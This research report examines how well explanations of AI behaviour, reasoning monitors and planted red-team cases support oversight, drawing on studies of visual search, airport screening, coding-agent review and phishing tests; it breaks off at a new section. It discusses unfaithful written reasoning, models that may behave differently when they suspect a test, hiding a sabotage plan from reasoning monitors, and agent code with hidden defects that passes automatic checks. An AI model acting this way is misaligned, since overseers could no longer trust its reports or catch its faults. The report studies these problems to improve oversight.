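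Comparing an explanation tool with a predictor that lacks it matters a lot here. Earlier work had credited the natural-language autoencoder with finding the causes of four strange behaviours, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian. The researchers gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. For every behaviour, both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool's answers may well be right, but these models could often have suggested them without it.

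The study is limited evidence about oversight. Its readers were all AI systems, and a person without time to study a long conversation might gain more from a summary of the activations. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also run the experiment directly, so the test is a proxy for harder questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

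### Written reasoning as an explanation

Oversight of language models uses written reasoning more directly than any other kind of explanation, because both monitors and people read it. If the text leaves out the real cause of an action, a monitor has to detect the problem from the action itself.

*Would this change your answer?* gives two examples from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, the researchers asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

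In the other example, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning contained nothing about how it would portray him. A reader could not have predicted the result from that reasoning, even though they could not have called it false.

Written reasoning may still help predictors despite such cases. Predictors who could read Qwen3-8B's reasoning scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the experiments where models answered without reasoning. The claims differed between the two experiments, so this is only weak evidence that the reasoning helped. A cleaner test would show predictors the same conversations with and without the reasoning.

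Harmless quirks may also be a poor guide to serious misbehaviour. A model can favour the first item on a list without writing out a plan, but it may need a written plan to sabotage a long project. Stress tests of reasoning monitors therefore have to include cases where the model has a reason to keep its plan out of its written reasoning.

Repeated testing seems most worthwhile for monitors that read a language model's reasoning. That reasoning comes from the model's training and may change with every version, whereas a heat map comes from a fixed procedure. A monitor that worked well on one model could therefore miss more problems on the next.

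### Persuading readers and helping them detect faults

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an output without making them better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

In the August 2026 study, researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, using results from the prompt-editing experiments as examples. They then gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effect of new edits. The explanations helped the weakest of these models but misled the strongest, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The strongest models already predicted well from the conversation alone and would have done better to ignore the explanations.

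Explanations from a tool can mislead in the same way. In one case, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma filled in a channel name, "xqc", that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. Before reading them, the predictor put the probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour at 56%. Afterwards it put the probability at 32%, but changing the default made the behaviour disappear.

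Elaborate explanations can also put readers off without improving detection, as they did with the AI overseers in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues.

An explanation that sounds candid needs the same scrutiny. The August study gave models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with a user's opinion about the verdict. The opinion changed the model's verdict in 150 cases and did not change it in another 150. The study then asked each model to explain its answer.

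Before training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the user's opinion as an influence about 1% of the time, whether or not it had affected the answer. After training, they cited it in 84% of cases where it had mattered and 82% of cases where it had not, so these citations were right only about half the time. Testing only the cases where the opinion mattered would have made the training look highly successful. A much larger Qwen model improved more convincingly, from 0% in both groups to 61% where the opinion had mattered and 31% where it had not.

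## Whether planted tests keep human reviewers alert

Explanations help reviewers only if they are still looking for problems. Faults were common in the experiments on explanations, but someone who checks an AI system's work for a living may go weeks without seeing one. Supporters of repeated red-teaming expect planted cases to keep that person alert. Most of the evidence comes from airport X-ray screening, medical images and laboratory search tasks, where psychologists have spent two decades studying why people miss things that rarely appear.

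### Why reviewers miss rare problems

In a typical experiment, people look at a long series of pictures and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites this standard result.

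Real problems can be rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. People doing such work also get little correction. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) note in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that searchers outside the laboratory usually know when they have found something but not when they have missed something.

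When targets become rare, people want more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion) and stop searching each picture sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of X-ray screening research, reports that searchers look at fewer objects per picture and answer "absent" more quickly.

The criterion shift is large. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and a prevalence of around 50%. The criterion was 1.80 between-participant standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices, so training doesn't seem to prevent it.

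These figures don't show how much of the problem is early quitting, because researchers calculate the criterion from people's final answers. Someone who stops looking early misses more targets but also comes across fewer harmless objects that might fool them. Detections and false alarms both fall, which looks like a stricter criterion in the calculation. Caruso and colleagues describe both early quitting and a stricter criterion as causes, but don't estimate how many of the extra misses come from each.

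Eye tracking gives a rough idea of how often people miss targets because they never look at them. In one of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched arrays of letters, about a fifth of which contained a target. Without any help, they missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of the targets, slightly more than half of those they missed, and looked at about 14% but passed over them. The experiment had no condition in which targets were common, so it can't show how much each kind of miss contributes to the prevalence effect. People can also fail to look at a target without quitting early.

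A reviewer who reads a suspicious entry in an AI agent's log but dismisses it may need a lower threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold would not help a reviewer who approves the work before reaching the entry.

### Planted cases raise detection, and often false alarms too

Airports already plant test cases on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners see threats more often with the system and get feedback they would otherwise lack. The system also scores screeners, and at many airports under EU rules, those who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

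At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of projected threat images, a figure that comes without a false-positive rate. Their detection rate for real weapons could be very different. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. The two figures come from different places and probably from different kinds of test, but the large gap between them is a reason not to treat a projection score as a measure of airport security.

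Some projected threats are also easy to recognise as tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible artefact, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The faults were mostly confined to images of loose items in trays, 65% of which had at least one, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases.

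If screeners learn to look for artefacts, they could keep scoring well while getting worse at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues nevertheless think the system serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

It is less clear whether projection helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which airports using the system detected more threats than those without it. Screeners in that research also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system early may also have other advantages, such as better training. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check.

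Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one in which participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images contained a target, and told participants how they did on each one. Participants missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones.

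They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell weapons from harmless objects, stayed about the same. The bursts had only undone the criterion shift. Getting this result for 20 real targets took 200 planted ones.

Two later experiments were more encouraging. A burst lowered the criterion and also raised sensitivity, both among newly trained airport screeners and among cytologists looking for signs of cervical cancer. Chen and Howe's explanation is that rarity reduces sensitivity for some materials but not others, and that bursts can only restore sensitivity lost to rarity.

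According to Peltier and Becker, bursts were the only one of seven remedies in the original series that increased detection of rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, though one might have expected it to stop them from quitting early.

Planted cases may work partly by worrying people. Kunar and colleagues gave untrained participants mammograms to search, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group saw a message saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real performance. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no message but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell scans with cancer from scans without it did not change significantly. Kunar and colleagues also tried to reduce both kinds of error by giving false feedback about both, but misses did not fall and false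 alarms still rose.

A programme that produces more false alarms may still be worthwhile if each alarm only means that someone opens a bag or reruns a test.

### Whether the benefit reaches other kinds of problem

An AI developer can only plant problems it has thought of, so planted cases are much more useful if they also help reviewers notice other kinds of problems. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments, using planted pictures they call probe trials.

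In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Each student did a 250-array search twice, once with extra arrays added and once without. Only 10% of the ordinary arrays contained a T, and students got feedback only on the extra ones. For about half the students, the 50 extra arrays came in one block, and half of them contained a T. For the others, the extra arrays were scattered through the task and all contained a T. Students detected more Ts in the ordinary arrays when extra arrays were added, by about the same amount in both versions, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An organisation could therefore scatter planted cases through the day instead of taking reviewers off their work for a long session.

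The second experiment had 160 participants and two possible targets, a T or an O. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os.

| Share of planted targets that matched | Effect on finding that target in ordinary arrays |
|---|---|
| 0% | No benefit |
| 20% | Small benefit, at the edge of statistical significance |
| 50% | Clear benefit |
| 80% | Clear benefit |
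| 100% | Largest benefit |

People who had practised only on Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os, even though they had searched for both letters throughout and knew that either could appear.

The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. Four-fifths of the planted targets were of one letter, and when participants began searching an array, they looked first at shapes resembling that letter. Planting cut the share of targets they never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%, mostly by helping with the letter they had seen often. They did not inspect significantly more shapes before answering "absent". So the planted cases changed where people looked, with little sign that they searched more thoroughly. (In the other three experiments, people did take slightly longer to answer "absent", so a more thorough search may have contributed there.)

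Becker and colleagues interpret these results as improved sensitivity, because detection rose while false alarms did not. However, false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′, which makes the interpretation less secure. In the fourth experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false-alarm rate had been 1% beforehand, an increase to about 1.5% would have been enough to produce that gain with no change in sensitivity. The researchers saw no sign of an increase, but they could easily have missed one of half a percentage point.

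Earlier work supports the finding that the benefit is narrow. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of pictures did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, whereas often seeing one tool did help them find a rarer one. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), people switched between two searches. How often targets appeared in one search affected performance in the other only when the items looked alike.

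We can't assume this also holds for AI review. Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common, and they think a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general. A reviewer reading an agent's log looks for meaning more than for shapes, and "the agent did something nobody asked for" might be a broad enough category to cover many faults. But a reviewer whose planted cases all involve deleted files might get better only at noticing deleted files. A red team could test this with little effort by leaving one kind of problem out of the regular tests and planting it later.

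### What feedback does

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who were told how they did after every picture shifted further towards answering "absent" than people who got no feedback. The difference in this criterion shift was 0.97 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86).

Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a harmless picture was harmless, so people learn how rare targets are and adjust. Without feedback, they are less certain and may suspect they have missed some.

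Feedback has the opposite effect in the burst experiments because people get it only on the planted blocks, where targets are common. In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues tested 81 new participants to see whether planting helped without feedback. Planting helped people find the more frequently planted letter with or without feedback, which suggests that most of the benefit came from targets seeming more common. For the letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets, planting produced a small gain with feedback, significant only on a one-sided test, and no gain without it.

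So an organisation that plants test cases should probably tell reviewers when they miss one. It should be more careful with a dashboard that confirms every routine approval, because repeatedly telling reviewers that they were right to find no problem could teach them to expect none. Summaries at the end of a block did not show the same effect, but the evidence on them comes from a single publication.

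The size of the feedback effect is uncertain. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger criterion shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Few studies used a prevalence below 1%, although much real screening takes place in that range.

Telling reviewers that problems are common may not work as well as planting some for them to find. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that people search differently depending on whether their expectations come from experience or from instructions.

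### Planted cases or a second reviewer

Planted cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones, so Chen and Howe compared planting with another use of the same hours.

Chen and Howe started from the procedure at Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person read each image at first, which halved the number of real images per reader. They filled the freed time with planted images that always contained a target. This raised the prevalence each reader saw from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the planted images in advance, since a clinic could hardly deceive its radiologists.

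In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T. Planted tests probably raised both detection and false alarms, and weak evidence suggested that they also improved sensitivity. In the second, the targets were blurry discs that looked more like tumours. Detection probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

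The result is weak evidence about radiologists because only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment, most participants were students, and the two procedures used different rules for the final review. But it shows that people who know about planted cases still respond to them, so a red team may not have to keep the whole programme secret. It also suggests that planting works worst where harmless cases resemble problems, which is likely when the problem is subtle misbehaviour by an AI system.

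Double reading is also not a very strong alternative. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it helps little with rare targets because the two readers tend to miss the same ones, but Kunar and colleagues list it among the methods that work. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and warn that a second reader may cost too much.

Choosing different people may matter more than either. Peltier and Becker describe a study of 40 people searching for rare targets in which three found none and eight found all. In their own study of 141 students, five quick measures, including visual memory and the ability to sustain attention, accounted for more than half the variation in performance. Even if planted cases never make anyone more alert, they could help with selection by showing which reviewers consistently find problems.

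### When an AI agent wrote the work

In a recent experiment closer to AI oversight, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a hidden defect for another, and visibly failing code for the third. The code with hidden defects passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

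In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero.

Participants resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 79% of the attempts where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

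The visible failures can be used to test alertness because they resemble planted cases that a reviewer is certain to notice. Overall, they made no difference. Participants resolved 38.9% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

Timing seemed to matter more. When the hidden defect came right after the visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (p = .046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people check more carefully after a visible failure but relax again after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive.

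Even that may overstate the evidence, because the 11 tasks came from only six people, each of whom saw the tasks in the same order in both rounds. If they had resolved two defects instead of one, a simple exact test on the tasks would give a p-value of about 0.14. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but the reported figure for all tasks after a failure is 40%.

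The pattern is also odd for an effect that fades. If a failure makes people alert for a while, their performance should later return to its usual level, about 39% here, but it fell to 9%. With so few tasks, the 50% straight after a failure is not clearly better than 39%. The correct task may have left people more relaxed than they were at the start, but it is at least as likely that these six people were unlucky or met harder tasks.

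The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task but only 8% of attempts at one that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The difference between the two groups remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average difficulty (p = .020). But only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, so there is a limit to how well any adjustment can separate the effect of timing from the effect of the task.

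The change between the two rounds was larger and better supported. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects participants resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second round (p = .009 after adjusting for differences between tasks). Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 to 4.09).

| What participants did on tasks with a hidden defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
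|---|---|---|
| Checked the work beyond the automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved it | 28% | 51% |

Participants were equally willing to check in both rounds. They improved because they targeted their checks better and understood what they found, which seems more like learning than alertness. Feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant received it, so there is no comparison group. Participants had also completed three tasks with the agent by the second round, so practice may explain some of the gain.

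Participants may also have learned to expect traps in the experiment. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is sensible in a test, but it might not carry over to ordinary work, where most code contains no trap. The published results don't include how often participants wrongly "corrected" sound code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from greater suspicion.

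Participants in this study left most of the hidden defects in place, even though a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect and another third an obvious one, so rarity can't explain the misses. In 23 of the 71 attempts, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced the evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. Skill also mattered, as beginners resolved 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. More frequent planted tests would do little to help reviewers who are already checking but don't know what to look for.

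### How long alertness lasts

The direct evidence suggests that alertness is brief. Chen and Howe, citing earlier experiments, say the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen pictures, so they planted images throughout the task. Becker and colleagues also spread their probe trials through the task, so their results show a benefit while planting continues but not what happens afterwards. If the coding result is real, one uneventful task may be enough to end the effect.

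How often a red-team programme should plant tests depends on how long each one keeps reviewers alert. Suppose a planted case sharpens a reviewer's attention for the next 40 cases, and the reviewer handles 200 a day. One test a day would then cover a fifth of the work, and a campaign every three months would cover almost none of it. Threat image projection is closer to what alertness seems to require, because it runs all the time. Occasional campaigns may still be worthwhile to measure how good reviewers are or to teach them what faults look like. What they learn about faults could well outlast their alertness, although none of these experiments retested people weeks later.

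Laboratory results could also exaggerate the problem. Participants in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the search. They also cite research suggesting that attention may not decline during real breast-screening sessions as it does in the laboratory. A reviewer who believes an AI agent could do serious damage might stay alert without any planted cases.

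None of these studies compares how professional reviewers of AI systems perform with and without planted cases. Such a study would have to run for months and record false alarms as well as detections. It would also need to include problems unlike the planted ones, because the letter experiments found no benefit for those. We don't know how often these reviewers meet real problems, or how many planted cases it would take to change what they expect. But companies have been sending their staff fake phishing emails for years, which provides a much longer record of how repeated tests affect people at work.

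## What years of phishing tests show about repeated exercises

A phishing email poses as a message from a colleague, a bank or an IT department to get its reader to follow a link, open a file or hand over a password. Many organisations test their own staff with imitation phishing emails. These tests are the closest large-scale record of how repeated red-teaming affects the people it targets. Testers write deceptive messages, staff receive them unannounced during ordinary work, and software records who falls for them over months or years. Staff have a reason to stay alert between tests because real attacks arrive in the same inbox.

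Most programmes also try to teach people who click the link in a test email by showing them a page that explains the mistake, a practice known as embedded training. If failures become less common, the cause could be the tests themselves, people being told they failed, or the lesson.

### A trial with an untrained group

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten test emails that UC San Diego Health sent to over 19,500 employees in eight monthly rounds during 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. Four groups got training if they clicked. The training was either a page of text or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email the person had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error page.

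Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often. Averaging the published rates over the ten emails gives about 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it. The odds of failing were 9.5% lower with training (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small compared with the differences between lures, the stories used in the emails. A notice about the recipient's Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

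The benefit of training also varied with the lure. A warning about a login account fooled 3.4% of untrained employees and about 1.1% of trained ones, while the vacation email fooled about 31% of both groups.

On average, the four kinds of training performed almost identically. Ho and colleagues found differences only when they looked at who finished the training. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. Completing a page of text showed no such benefit, and each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure, possibly because only people who keep failing can complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues doubt that the interactive result is just due to careful people choosing to finish, because careful people should have finished the text pages too. But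 an interactive exercise takes more effort than pressing a button under some text, so finishing one may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. About 10% of staff failed a typical test, so the other 90% received no training from it. Passing one test was also weak evidence that an employee was safe, because 56% of employees had failed at least once by the eighth round.

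All five groups received phishing tests, so the trial measures what training adds to testing. It doesn't compare employees who are tested regularly with employees who are never tested, which is the comparison that matters most for red-teaming.

### A halving without an untrained group

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees through 2024, at 20 companies owned by one European holding company. Each employee received up to ten test emails, and anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before going back to work. In January, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate roughly halved within six months and then levelled off, averaging 4.2% in the last quarter.

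The study had no untrained comparison group. Tóth and colleagues instead compare the final rate with an average of 4.1% among organisations with continuing training, a figure from KnowBe4, which sells such training. The companies ended up close to that average, but the comparison doesn't show what their rate would have been without the programme.

The drop in failures has other possible causes. The 31 email templates had success rates from 0% to 36%, and employees received different mixes of them. A fake request to update personal information fooled 10.8% of recipients, while a notice about a change to the VPN fooled 3.6%. If the January emails were more like the personal information request and the autumn emails more like the VPN notice, failures could have halved without anyone learning anything. The lowest failure rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday, and unopened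 emails counted as passes.

New employees' results offer some evidence that the programme worked. They made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of failures. However, they were also less familiar with the company's genuine emails.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once never failed again, but this doesn't show that training made them 70% less likely to repeat the mistake, as they conclude. If every employee got ten emails, had the study's average 5.1% chance of failing each one, and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed would fail only once. Some people are more easily fooled than others, which would lower that figure, so the reported 70% could occur without any learning.

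### Training that backfired, and reminders that helped

Two studies from ETH Zurich did have untrained groups. The first, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), covered 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight test emails over 15 months. Half of them, chosen at random, saw an optional training page when they fell for a test email.

The half with training did worse. People in it took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Each half was sent about 59,000 emails, so that is roughly 4.6 dangerous actions per 100 emails compared with 3.7. More people in the trained half also clicked on two or more emails (801 compared with 647).

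A survey after the experiment suggested a reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

The second study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder. It sent three test emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some who failed saw a training page immediately. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in a control group were never told they had failed. The table covers employees who fell for at least one test.

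| What happened after a failure | Employees | Fell for two tests | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning worked at least as well as the lesson, and adding the lesson to the warning made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people about phishing, and their interviews with 25 employees support this. Those who had failed repeatedly knew the usual signs of a phishing email, though almost none had read the training page. They had been busy and hadn't been looking for the signs.

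*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff. Some received mindfulness training, and others received rules for spotting phishing. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a phishing test than either the rules group or people with no training.

The evidence for reminders has weaknesses, though. The warning email also carried a threat and involved the manager, and the ETH researchers never tested a plain reminder. The numbers are also small, since 7.9% of the control group is only ten people. One group that got both the warning and compulsory next-day training fell for two tests 20.0% of the time, so the rates in the table could easily have come out differently.

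### How quickly the effect fades

The studies may disagree partly because they tested employees at different intervals. In the second ETH study, emails arrived at least two weeks apart, and telling employees they had failed helped. In the San Diego study, emails arrived monthly, and training helped slightly. In the first ETH study, emails arrived about two months apart on average, and training didn't help at all. This pattern would fit a reminder that lasts a few weeks, and it resembles the short-lived effect of planted cases in visual search. But the three workforces differed, and a fading reminder can't explain why trained employees did worse than untrained ones.

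Knowledge seems to last somewhat longer than alertness. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level after one to five months.

The best spacing is unclear. Luo compared three training schedules among more than 8,000 employees over eight months in *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*. The seminar abstract seems to favour gradually longer gaps between sessions, but the sentence reporting the result compares this expanding schedule with itself and gives no figures. The result also concerns how well people remember what they learned, so longer gaps could still be a mistake if tests mainly serve to remind people to pay attention.

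### Why laboratory results looked better

Early laboratory studies found that embedded training worked well. Ho and colleagues point out that laboratory volunteers do the training, for 15 minutes in one study, while most employees close the training page within seconds.

Researchers writing in *MIS Quarterly* add that workplace training reaches too few people. After three large experiments, they recommended sending everyone an explanation once a test is over, including those who passed, according to a University of South Florida summary (2025). They also think people become defensive when they are taught right after failing, though a co-author quoted by Stevens News describes this only as a likely factor. The second ETH study partly supports them. Next-day training worked about as well as immediate training, but not significantly better, and only the next-day training was compulsory.

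Making training mandatory doesn't seem to solve the problem on its own. In the same study, employees required to complete training after failing twice did no better than similar employees who weren't required to. At San Diego, where everyone had to take an annual security course, people who had taken it recently failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

### False trends from changing lures

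Much of the apparent success of phishing programmes could come from changes in the test emails. If San Diego had begun with the vacation email and finished with the one about login accounts, it could have reported a 94% fall in failures even if its staff had become no better at spotting phishing. The opposite order would have made a good programme look very bad.

Testers can't reliably avoid this by choosing emails that look equally hard. Two of San Diego's lures concerned employee benefits, yet one fooled 7.6% of recipients and the other 30.8%. The US standards agency NIST has a scale that rates an email by how many warning signs it contains and how closely it matches the recipient's normal work. The research poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that emails with higher ratings drew more clicks. These ratings should reduce the problem, but they only approximate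 how tempting an email will be at a particular workplace.

Randomisation is more dependable. The San Diego study sent its emails in four different orders and included untrained employees in each, so it could compare trained and untrained employees who had received the same email in the same month.

AI red-teaming has the same problem, and changes in detection rates can understate or overstate a monitor's improvement. A monitor that catches 70% of attacks every year may be improving if the red team is becoming more skilled. A rising detection rate may only reflect testers running out of ideas and repeating easy attacks.

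### What clicks leave out

Staff can also pass a test because they recognise it. Some employees interviewed in the second ETH study believed that they rarely received real phishing emails at work and that most of the ones they saw were tests, which they could fail without much consequence. One person who had fallen for two of the three emails was confident that they had never received a real phishing email.

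The most impressive result of the first ETH study was that adding a short warning to a suspicious email reduced dangerous actions by about two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998 in groups of equal size. But the company put these warnings only on test emails, so here too employees could have learned to recognize the tests. The effect on real attacks might be smaller.

Click rates also don't distinguish employees who report a phishing email from those who just delete it, although a report can protect colleagues too. In the 2022 study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a reporting button. Employees reported about 9% of the test emails, with no sign of fatigue over 15 months. Around 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months, employees' reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. An organisation where more people click but someone reports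 every attack within minutes may be safer than one with fewer clicks and no reports.

It is uncertain whether tests encourage this reporting. Among participants, who had eight extra suspicious emails to report, 29% used the button at least once, compared with about 24% of 6,300 employees outside the experiment. Employees told that they had correctly reported an attack went on to report more, but the analysis moved people who had never made a correct report into the comparison group, which could create such a difference by itself. In the 2024 study, promising a box of chocolates made no difference to reporting. Rozema and Davis found that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, but didn't state in their poster how many of the extra reports were correct.

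The largest omission in these studies is that none measured false alarms, meaning how often employees ignored a genuine email because it looked suspicious. About 68% of the reports in the first ETH study were correct, but that isn't a false-positive rate. Someone who never follows a link would pass every test but might be unable to do their job. The small gains from training could therefore reflect greater caution (a shift in criterion) with no improvement in telling phishing from ordinary mail. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) presents a discussion among experts who also stress that these programmes need more meaningful measures of whether they work.

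### What carries over to people who review AI output

Of the lessons from phishing tests, the need for a comparison group applies most directly to AI oversight. If reviewers of an AI system miss half as many planted faults after a year of tests, the developer needs to know whether the faults became easier to find and whether reviewers who received no tests also improved. Even the best phishing trials lack an untested group, so they don't establish whether regular testing keeps people alert.

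The findings on feedback probably apply to AI oversight too. A developer that plants a fault in reviewers' work should explain it afterwards to all of them, including those who caught it or never received it. The explanation should not let reviewers who missed the fault conclude that another safeguard would have stopped it.

The benefit may differ in size for AI reviewers. Hospital staff have patients to look after and treat email security as a distraction, whereas a reviewer's main job is to find problems, so reviewers may take feedback more seriously. An employer can also test them every day, which most office workers would find intolerable.

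The finding that the lesson adds little to the reminder may apply only to phishing. There are only a few signs of a phishing email, and the employees interviewed for the second ETH study already knew them. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often didn't know what to look for, so teaching AI reviewers about the faults could help them more than reminding them again to be careful.

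People who review AI output also get less protection from their colleagues than employees who receive phishing emails do. Phishers often send similar emails to many people, so one alert employee can stop the campaign. A reviewer may be the only person who sees a piece of AI output, so nobody else can catch a fault the reviewer misses. If a model repeats a fault across many tasks, however, one report could prompt a search for other instances. Red teams therefore have good reason to record how quickly reviewers report a fault, as well as how many notice it.

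## Whether repeated checks become formulaic

Some employees in the phishing studies had come to assume that most suspicious emails at work were tests. A check can keep producing good scores long after people have adapted to it. This could happen to human red-teaming in at least four ways. Defenders may tune their safeguards to a fixed test set, and the staff or models under test may learn to recognise the tests. Testers may narrow the scope to problems that are easy to score, and an organisation may start to care more about passing than about finding faults. All of this can happen without bad faith, and scores might even improve.

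### Tuning to a fixed list

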